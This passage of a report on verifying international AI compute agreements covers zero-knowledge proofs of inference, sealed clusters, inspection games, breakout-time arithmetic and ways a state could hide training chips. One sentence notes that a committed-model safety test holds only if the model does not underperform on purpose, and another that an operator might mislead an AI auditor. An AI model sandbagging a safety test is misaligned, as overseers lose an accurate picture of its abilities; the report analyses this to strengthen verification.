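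Committing to data takes very little time. In a test on a language model with 7 billion weights, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that committing to every intermediate value of a computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds. But the faster method then checks a few values at random, and each check reveals some of the model's weights.

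A hash cannot show that a hidden file obeys the rules, so something has to examine the file's contents. The sealed clusters of computers described earlier do this, and Baker and colleagues say both sides must be able to secure them physically. Such a cluster is an information barrier for software, since it reveals only whether the file complies.

Limiting a check's output to yes or no can make it impossible to steal a model through the answers. Each answer carries at most one bit, so a million answers carry at most 125 kilobytes, while a large model may fill a terabyte. Small secrets are more exposed, because twenty well-chosen questions can identify the number of chips at a site from a million possibilities. The parties would need to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how many each side can ask.

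*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) builds such a limit into a more flexible system. It places an AI auditor in a protected area of a processor, where the auditor can read private code or data and answer a verifier's questions. The verifier gets signed answers but no raw data, and a cap on the number of questions keeps it from reconstructing the code. This would help with rules too vague for a simple program to check. However, one version sends some of the private information to the company that runs the AI model, which rivals would be unlikely to accept. An operator might also write its code to mislead the auditor.

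### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a sealed room. The operator commits to a model and then proves that this model gave a certain output for a certain input. The verifier can check the proof without the weights. To produce it, the operator turns the whole computation into equations on whole numbers and answers random challenges, which come from the verifier or a hash function. A false computation would almost certainly fail these challenges.

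Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes a lot of computation. The table combines figures from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but the systems used different models and proved different statements, so their times are not directly comparable.

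| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to produce the proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | A complete sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token text | 401 billion | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | Yes |
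| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small add-on to the model | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations tested | Yes |

Proofs of inference are becoming affordable. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Per weight and token, that is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM needed in 2024. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights.

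Operators would also have to change the models they run. A proof needs an exact definition of every step, and the inconsistent rounding described earlier makes that impossible. Sable therefore runs a version of each model that uses only whole numbers. For one model, this version and the original agreed on the most likely next token at only 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text.

Proving a full training run is still impractical. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. If the same ratio held for full training, a cluster that trained a model in 30 days would need 82 years to prove the run. Proving a random thousandth of the steps would take about as long as the run, while repeating those steps in a sealed cluster would take 43 minutes.

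Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving something about the finished model. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. It then proves that the committed model earned the reported score. This method can verify that a model passed a required safety test, provided that the model doesn't perform below its abilities on the test. It doesn't show how much compute went into training and, like re-execution, cannot rule out other work on the same chips. Verifying a limit on training runs would still require the taps, sensors or accounting described earlier.

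### Trusting the instrument

All these methods run on equipment, and each side has a different reason to distrust it. The inspector fears a trapdoor that makes the device approve a fake, while the host, the party being inspected, fears a side channel that carries secrets out, such as a faint radio signal or a pattern in the timing of messages. Glaser and colleagues call the host's check for leaks certification and the inspector's check for tampering authentication. Because the device has handled secrets, it usually stays with the host between visits, so the inspector has to authenticate it again each time.

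Designing a verification device jointly lets both sides examine every part before it is used on anything secret. Britain and Norway built an information barrier together and tested it on a mock bomb called Odin, which contained cobalt and sodium sources instead of plutonium. This let them argue about the engineering without exposing a real warhead. Publishing the design also lets outside experts look for flaws, and Baker and colleagues recommend open designs for the security features of AI chips. But publication only helps if the finished device matches the published design.

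Random selection addresses part of that problem. American engineers assembled one warhead-checking system from ordinary commercial parts. They used "blind buying", so that suppliers did not know what the parts were for, and chose at random which ones to install. For a monitoring device, one side could supply 20 copies, and the other could pick ten to take apart and ten to use. If five of the 20 were rigged, the chance that none of the five would be taken apart is less than 2 percent. With two rigged devices, the chance rises to 24 percent. Random selection does not help if every copy has the same flaw and nobody can recognise it.

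Hidden flaws in chips can be extremely hard to recognise, and owners cannot repair them with a software update. A saboteur could alter the chemical impurities in a few transistors without changing the visible layout, insert a harmful block into a design bought from another company, or swap the chip inside its package. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning chips and comparing the result with the original design, but list the comparison as an unsolved research problem. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and others concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

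Old electronics are one way to guard against sabotaged inspection equipment. In *Hardware Security at the Limit*, Glaser (2018) connects trusted warhead measurement with "vintage verification", which uses processors made long before anyone would have thought of sabotaging them for an inspection. Their circuits are also large enough to examine under a microscope. A 1970s processor can count radiation, but it is far too slow to handle a data center's traffic or rerun a modern model.

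Cankaya and colleagues' network tap uses glass splitters, so it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The inspected party controls when each hash leaves, so the verifying party's device cannot hide a message in the timing. The tap also needs random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the tap combines them bit by bit, giving 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If one side contributes 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side is honest.

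A sealed cluster can also pair a computer from each side, but both computers would need to have access to the secrets. The walls, power lines and repair staff would therefore have to be closely controlled to prevent leaks.

### Testing together before a treaty

Rivals have tested each other's instruments before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans favoured a cable buried near the bomb, which the shock wave crushes at a speed that depends on the explosion's power, while the Soviets favoured seismometers. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September.

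Two years later the governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty finally entered into force. Because the cable could also pick up signals about the bomb's design, the protocol let the testing side install equipment to block them. Each side had seen the other's instruments work on a real explosion at its own test site, which a laboratory demonstration could not have shown.

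The Group of Scientific Experts began work even further ahead of an agreement. From 1976, seismologists from East and West met in Geneva to design a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, and tried out their ideas in large international exercises. Diplomats built on this work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has not entered into force, but its network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

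Daley uses the group as evidence that shared technical work can come before political agreement, but notes that it took two decades and could rely on existing arms control institutions. For AI, he proposes short cycles of testing, which could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Chip makers, cloud companies, security agencies and independent scientists would measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. The pilots that Amodo and Lucid Computing began in 2026 cover some of this, but in a joint experiment, American and Chinese engineers would also try to defeat the same device.

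### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A program that finds a forbidden training run in power records can also use those records to work out a laboratory's research schedule. Even a narrow report may reveal a good deal when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping data. The inspected party responds by handing over less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying again.

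Coe and Vaynman's theory helps show when this would happen. Better analysis reduces the access inspectors need to catch a cheat, but it also reduces the access that is safe to grant. The room for agreement shrinks only if the safe amount falls faster than the necessary amount. Daley gives no measurements that would show whether it does, and new equipment helped in at least one case, the missile sensor in the INF talks. His warning is most convincing for raw data that inspectors can store and analyse again years later.

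His remedy, which he calls filterability, requires that the evidence of compliance be separable from everything else and that the inspected party be able to check the separation. The agreement would specify what each monitoring channel can reveal beyond compliance. Technicians would test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. The agreement would also limit how long inspectors keep records and require proof of how they handled them. A power meter that sends inspectors a reading every second would fail this standard, but the same meter might pass if it were in a sealed box that reported once a month whether it had found a large training run.

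Some proposals offer less confidentiality. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the coalition's technical body would pass everything it receives to the United States, while China would run its own verification effort. The United States would get the fullest evidence, but every other member would have to accept that the United States would see its declarations and inspection results.

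Supporters of confidential technology are more optimistic than Daley because a well-designed check limits what any later analysis can extract. If a device reports only yes or no, even a much better AI cannot recover the power readings behind the answer. An honest party reveals even less, because its answers are expected. A thousand sites reporting compliance every day would produce 365,000 answers a year, but a rival would learn little from an unbroken series of yeses. It would learn more from missing reports, for example about breakdowns.

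Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reveals only whether each side is complying, but they note that a rival may penetrate the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. A sealed device that both sides have examined would reduce the number of people who see the secrets. Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but he considers it unproven that a whole monitoring regime could do the same against a hostile state. The protocol also would not restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

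Military data centers would be the hardest sites to verify. People would have to install and repair even a device that reports only yes or no, and they would see something of the site on every visit. A government could insist on excluding such sites, as Saddam Hussein tried to keep inspectors out of his palaces, but it could then run a forbidden computation there.

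## Detecting a violation early enough to respond

Even a device that protects every secret is of little use if its warning comes too late. An agreement protects the side that keeps it only if

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of the violation to the first credible alarm. Governments then need time to decide whether the alarm shows a breach, and more time to carry out a response that takes away the cheat's advantage. Together, these periods must be shorter than the breakout time, which is how long the cheat needs to reach the forbidden result. The IAEA based its timeliness goals for nuclear material on a similar comparison.

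### Breakout time for a training run

If an agreement limits the size of training runs, breakout time depends mainly on how many chips the cheat controls:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × FLOP per second × utilisation)

Ten thousand hidden H100-equivalents, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 percent utilisation, would together perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

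| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a strict limit on training runs: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A site with 10,000 chips would take three days to reach the lowest of these limits and nearly eight years to reach the highest.

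The longest times in the table are too reassuring, because a cheat would not wait eight years. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting, beyond which it would be better to start later with better chips and methods. This limit is about four and a half months at recent rates of progress, and would be about two years under a strict agreement that slowed progress. A cheat that wanted 10^27 FLOP would therefore try to hide about 39,000 chips and finish in two years. Parshall's figure is only 20,000 chips, because he assumes that the cheat trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. That assumption would halve all the times in the table.

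The breakout time limits how far apart inspections can safely be. If breakout takes 29 days, and governments need ten days to decide and seven to respond, 12 days remain for detection. Visits that never miss a violation could then be at most 12 days apart, since a cheat may start just after one. If each visit had a 50 percent chance of finding the violation, inspectors would need five visits in those 12 days to have a 97 percent chance of finding it. A cheat with 100,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in three days, before the governments had decided what to do.

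Short breakout times therefore call for constant monitoring. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers. Automatic meters may also be fast enough at known sites. In the data center simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector caught 44 percent of the best-disguised training runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours, and 87 percent within a day. Monitoring for longer than a day would hardly have helped, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up at all.

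Decisions may take longer than detection. Brazil and the IAEA needed months just to agree on a visit to the Resende enrichment plant. Daley wants the parties to agree before any alarm on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow.

The least certain number in the formula is the FLOP needed. A treaty can state an exact limit, but governments fear a capability, and nobody can calculate how much computation a dangerous model will take, because AI progress is too unpredictable and better algorithms keep lowering the amount. If a dangerous model took a tenth of the computation that negotiators assumed, the training time would shrink from 29 days to three. A cheat could also start from a model that it had trained legally. If that training had already used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same 10,000 chips would bring the total to 10^25 in two weeks. Inspectors should therefore plan for the lowest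 plausible amount of computation.

### When cheating stops paying

Inspectors can deter violations without catching every one. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied how best to use a small number of inspections when an inspector can check only some of a series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Mathematicians call this an inspection game. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey the resulting field, which now also covers auditing and environmental monitoring.

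In the simplest version, complying is worth 0 to the inspected party. A successful violation gains it G, and a violation that inspectors detect costs it L. If P is the probability of detection, the average value of cheating is

(1 − P) × G − P × L

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

P > G / (G + L)

The 32 percent in Gan's prisoner's dilemma follows from this formula, with G = 0.7 and L = 1.5.

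If the gain equals the loss, inspectors need a 50 percent chance of detection. They need 90 percent if the gain is nine times the loss and 99.9 percent if it is 999 times the loss. As the gain grows very large, the requirement approaches certainty, which no monitoring system can offer. This is a serious problem for AI, because some leaders may believe that superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance, and may expect to escape punishment if they win. The chance of detection should therefore include only detection early enough to stop the cheater from winning. Responding quickly also reduces the gain, and may be easier than raising the chance of detection from 99 to 99.9 percent.

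Reaching a high chance of detection takes fewer extra random checks than one might expect. If 1,000 checks give a 90 percent chance of finding a violation, 2,000 give 99 percent and 3,000 give 99.9 percent. This holds only if a check in the right place always reveals the violation. If a cheat has a 2 percent chance of finding a trick that no inspector can detect, the chance of detection can never exceed 98 percent, however many checks inspectors make.

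The condition also depends on what the inspected party believes. A government that overestimates its ability to hide a violation will cheat even if it is likely to be caught.

### Combining layers

If three independent layers of monitoring each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so together they detect it 87.5 percent of the time. Six such layers would detect it 98.4 percent of the time, which is the appeal of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose. They describe these layers as "largely independent", and the combined chance of detection depends heavily on how independent they are.

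Suppose that in one case in five, the cheat has a trick that defeats all three layers. Each layer still detects half of all violations, so it must detect 62.5 percent of the rest. Together, the layers now detect 76 percent of all violations. Adding more layers with the same weakness cannot raise the total above 80 percent.

Different layers of verification can share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews both depend on people being willing to talk, so a state that terrifies its engineers weakens both. Signed chip logs and location checks may rely on the same secret key inside the chip. A corrupt technician could tamper with a network tap and a power meter on the same visit. Designers should therefore choose layers that fail for different reasons, even if that means adding a weaker layer instead of another copy of the best one.

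Layers also have to work within the same deadline. In the earlier whistleblower example, a secret site with a staff of 50 had a 64 percent chance of exposure within a year. Over 29 days, the chance is only about 8 percent.

### The price of false alarms

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of three layers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest site, the chance that at least one does so is 14 percent. Requiring at least two layers to agree before inspectors act would reduce false alarms to 0.7 percent. But if each layer detects half of all violations, this rule would also lower the chance of detection from 87.5 percent back to 50 percent.

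False alarms increase with the number of inspections. Suppose one site in 1,000 is cheating, and a test detects 90 percent of cheats but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest sites. It will flag about 11 honest sites for each cheat it finds, so only about 8 percent of its alarms will be correct. A government is unlikely to abandon an agreement on that evidence. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the site, the probability that the site is cheating rises to about 89 percent. The second test takes time, which counts towards the deadline.

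Continuous monitoring gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. The detector in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation wrongly flags 1 percent of five-minute windows, and a day has 288 of them, so an honest data center would set off about three alarms a day. To avoid this, the researchers combine evidence across windows. Their test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every window by a factor that is larger when the window looks more like training. It raises an alarm only when the score passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, an honest data center has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching that score, however long inspectors watch. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the test raised three false alarms.

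False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, adds them to the condition for deterrence. If an honest party faces a false alarm with probability α and each one costs it F, detection has to exceed

(G + αF) / (G + L)

With G and L both equal to 1, F equal to 0.5 and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the required detection probability rises from 50 to 52.5 percent. The increase is small here, but inspectors cannot avoid it by making the test very cautious, because a test that never raises a false alarm will probably miss most violations too. Avenhaus finds that an inspector can do best by choosing a test just sensitive enough to deter cheating and credibly announcing that choice.

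### Inspections nobody can predict

If inspections follow a fixed timetable, a cheat knows when it is safe to break the rules. Suppose that a forbidden job takes ten days and leaves no trace once finished. If inspectors come on the first of every month, the cheat can start on the second and face no risk. If inspectors instead hold a daily lottery with a 1 in 30 chance of a visit, they make the same number of visits on average but have a 29 percent chance of arriving during the job. Inspectors also have to give short notice, because a cheat that learns of a visit in time can stop the job and remove the evidence.

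Limiting the number of inspections creates another weakness. In Dresher's game, the inspected party can count the visits and wait until the inspector has none left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the inspector's best response. With one inspection in 12 months, and a gain from undetected cheating equal to the loss from being caught, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of 1 in 13. If no visit takes place, the probability rises to 1 in 12 for the second month, and so on. Cheating still yields 85 percent of the full gain on average, compared with 18 percent when there are six inspections. Von Stengel also shows that if the inspector publicly commits to such a random schedule, the other side does best to obey the rules as long as any inspections remain.

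Checks work even better when the inspected party cannot see them. Avenhaus considers a year with a thorough inspection at the end and one extra inspection earlier. Suppose both always find a violation. If the cheat can see when the extra inspection has happened, the inspector's best choice is to hold it in the middle of the year, which leaves the cheat six months before detection. If the cheat cannot see it and the inspector times it at random, the average time before detection falls to about four and a half months. Inspectors cannot hide a visit from their hosts, but they can secretly choose which stored records to examine.

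Random visits can also help find hidden chips. Parshall imagines a cheater who spreads a training run across many American businesses, hiding 16 H100s behind each one's electricity meter. Each business must use at least five times as much power as the chips, and about 235,000 sites do. A run of 10^26 FLOP in two years would need about 130 of these sites, and inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130 with fewer than 3,000 random visits a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, so the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the main American workplace safety agency makes.

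If the cheat chose only very large businesses as hosts, the numbers would rise to about 6,700 and 40,000. All these estimates assume that inspectors never overlook chips during a visit and can trust the electricity data, which a rival government could falsify. Finding one site near the end of two years would also leave little time to locate the others.

### Three inspections or seven

The most famous argument about how many inspections are enough took place during the test-ban talks of the early 1960s. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious locations. According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union countered with three. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew their offer of inspections, saying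 that the West wanted to send "NATO spies".

The American negotiator Arthur Dean tried to derive the number of inspections from scientific evidence. His *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) describes his proposal of one inspection for every five seismic events that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists had said there were no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and Dean's upper limit of 100 events would mean 20 inspections. Because detection was improving, he was willing to come down to between eight and ten. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected any link between the number of inspections and the number of events. When Dean asked for his evidence, Kuznetsov replied that this would only prolong the discussion.

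Dean also objected that two or three inspections a year "would really only be one". He argued that the United States could never risk having none left, and that after the first there would be a great debate about using the others. The same problem arises in Dresher's game when the inspector runs out of visits.

The two sides disagreed about how many inspections the United States had offered. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 to accept what he believed was Dean's offer of two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The United States came down to seven in February 1963, but the Soviet Union stayed at two or three. The Harvard Crimson reported that the American government considered seven necessary to prevent secret tests below five kilotons, although advances in seismology had made its insistence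 appear unwarranted. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three. Within weeks the two countries and Britain signed the more limited treaty, which banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

A rough calculation shows how much the four disputed inspections mattered. Suppose that seismologists record 60 unidentified events in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random. Three inspections would have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 47 percent chance. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events and probably do better. Whether these chances would deter Moscow depends on how much it feared exposure, which seismology could not measure. By the condition for deterrence, seven inspections would be enough and three too few if the harm to Moscow from exposure was between about 1.1 and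 3.3 times its gain from cheating. If the harm was greater, three would be enough, and if it was smaller, even seven would be too few.

### Who decides what is enough

Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification whose work Daley draws on, argues that whether verification is adequate is a political judgment. Technical evidence rules out some positions, because instruments have known limits and evasion takes effort. Governments still have to decide how much risk to accept, and they sometimes exploit real uncertainty for political ends. Daley gives the example of muffling a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Both sides made technical claims, but those claims could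 not determine how much risk was acceptable.

The 1963 dispute supports Gallagher's view. The State Department summary records disagreement about the number of inspections even within the Kennedy administration. According to ADST (2016), an association that records the history of American diplomacy, Western governments also feared that a treaty with weak controls would set a bad precedent for later ones, a concern unrelated to seismology. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Krass pointed out that technical progress lasts, while political progress can reverse "almost overnight". The same monitoring system may therefore satisfy a government in a calm year but not in a crisis.

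Others try to give engineers a definite target. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* looks for ways to make sure that chips declared for inference are not training models. Its author would be confident of slowing training substantially if at least one of three conditions held:

- inspectors can account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory;
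- the operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes;
- repeating the model's answers reduces the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01 percent.

As far as the author knew, nobody had built a prototype that met any of these thresholds. They are more useful than a demand for "effective" verification because they can be tested. But they reflect one person's judgment of what is enough, and a government that feared a smaller violation could reasonably ask for 99 percent.

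The two views conflict less than they seem to. Parshall calculates inspection numbers in detail but calls the detection goal "largely a political decision". Governments have to choose the smallest violation that matters, the required chance of detecting it, the deadline, and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Engineers can then test whether a system meets those requirements. Daley warns that if governments leave the requirements vague, opponents can present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. He proposes tests with disclosed funding, independent replication, and threat models that the parties agree on beforehand. For sensitive tests, a panel that both sides trust would keep the methods secret but publish the conclusions and their margins of error.

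The parties might write such a standard as a rule, like Dean's ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Under that rule, the number of inspections falls as instruments improve, and the parties don't have to renegotiate it. The ratio was still a political choice, and it failed because Moscow would not discuss the evidence behind it. An AI agreement could similarly require a given chance of detecting a forbidden run before it is half finished. Inspectors would then have to work faster as chips improved or as dangerous models needed less computation.

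## When dangerous AI needs less compute

A fixed amount of compute can train a more capable AI model every year, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium can make a bomb today just as it could in 1970. A compute limit that is low enough to prevent a dangerous model when governments sign an agreement may therefore be too high a year or two later.

Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations that training takes. Faster chips fit those operations into a smaller building, and new methods spread them over many buildings. A developer can also gain capability with little training of its own by running a model for longer, training it on another model's answers, or copying a finished model.

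### Better algorithms and data

Researchers measure software progress by the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The usual figure is threefold, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

Newer data suggest that compute requirements are falling faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute later models needed to match earlier ones fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on the averaging method. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours a halt to frontier development, and its staff wrote the draft treaty discussed earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.) Anson Ho's best guess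 has risen to tenfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The range is so wide because there is little data. Analysts usually pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the compute needed fell. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so an estimate may rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold this way, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold, and called the method quite unreliable. Developers can also tune a model to the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

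Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, and that some of it appears only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds generally, someone with a small hidden cluster benefits much less from new algorithms than the headline rates imply. But the study extrapolated from tiny models to runs about 100,000 times larger and left out the gains from better data.

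### Faster chips and scattered sites

Faster chips make a training run cheaper and easier to hide, even though the number of operations stays the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates about 1.5 times. If the number of operations needed for a given capability also falls threefold each year, the hardware cost falls about fourfold. Newer chips also use less electricity per operation, so a secret site draws less power.

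Ordinary training keeps the chips close together because they exchange results after every batch of data. A method called DiLoCo trains a separate copy of the model at each site for up to 500 steps, then merges the results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports tests in which an improved version ran about as fast across distant sites as in one place, while ordinary training became more than 10 to 20 times slower.

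Splitting a training run across sites wastes some compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), eight sites need about 1.5 times as much compute as one, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much. Parshall also finds that the extra compute matters only when there are many sites with little memory and slow connections.

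*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to spread training across locations. Large companies can link their own data centers, which inspectors could still find because each site is big. For example, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Volunteers and small firms can also pool their chips over the internet, which is harder for inspectors to detect.

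Epoch AI found that these pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. At the end of 2025 they were still around 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs, and Epoch AI considers it unlikely that they will catch up this decade. But a run far below frontier scale can still exceed a low limit, such as the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP. The largest active network Epoch AI found performed 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, enough to pass that limit in 13 days. About 140 sites with 16 H100s each could match that speed at 40 percent utilisation. The treaty would leave individual 16-H100 clusters unmonitored. Linking them would be a violation, but inspectors would first have to discover the link.

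### Capability without a large training run

Models can also become more capable by working longer on each problem. Developers train "reasoning" models to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. On some benchmarks, this training method brought as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model.

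Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if a model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of compute for inference, its owner needs a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. They would then have to check inference as well as training. This protection also weakens over time, because inference is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms alone account for about a threefold fall.

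In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a better "teacher" model. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. A FLOP limit that counts only the student's training would miss most of the compute used to produce its capability. Distillation mainly helps developers catch up, since it requires access to a model that already has the capability.

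Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights needs no training compute. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He concludes that an agreement has to stop developers from making dangerous models, because containing them afterwards would mean monitoring even very small clusters.

### A threshold that stands still

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train when governments sign an agreement banning training runs of that size or larger. If the compute needed then falls threefold a year, the ban stops covering the model almost immediately. After a year, a developer could legally train it with a third of the original compute.

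The table shows how many chips at 40 percent utilisation could finish the run in 29 days, the breakout time used in the previous section.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed, falling threefold a year | H100-equivalents for a 29-day run | The same if the need falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 100 |
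| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 370 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 120 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 14 | Less than 1 |

A cheater willing to wait 290 days would need only a tenth as many chips. The starting size of 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites reliably find, so by the second year inspectors would be searching for sites that look like hospitals or supermarkets from the outside.

Negotiators could allow for this by setting the limit well below the compute needed for dangerous AI. A limit at a tenth of that amount would hold for about two years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, but for only one year at Ho's tenfold rate. MIRI expects a fall of about twentyfold in the coming year, which would use up the margin in nine months.

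### The part of enforcement that breaks first

Koopmanschap and Barten define an enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. They looked for this point in each of the three tasks described earlier: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible as the threshold falls. Inspectors monitor each declared chip individually, and they can have a site's power cut if they cannot tell what it is doing. New chips still come from a few factories, no matter how few chips a violation requires. A very low threshold might make simpler chips sufficient, and a secret factory could produce those, but the factory would be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

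Finding hidden chips has no comparable fallback, and it gets harder as the site needed for dangerous AI gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this task to fail first, somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents, though they acknowledge that the figure comes from a single public analysis.

Keeping new chips out of secret sites would stop the number of hidden chips from growing, but the chips already there could still become more useful. In the threefold example, 1,000 hidden H100s would need 290 days to train the dangerous model at first and 32 days two years later.

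Checks on declared chips may also weaken more than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. In the earlier accounting example, a 5 percent error at a cluster of 10,000 chips left 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP a month unexplained. That is a twentieth of the original threshold but more than the dangerous model would need after three years. Inspectors could still order a shutdown, but the owner would then lose the permitted uses that made the agreement acceptable.

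### Where the proposals draw the line

Four 2025 proposals from the previous section limit training runs: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the draft treaty.

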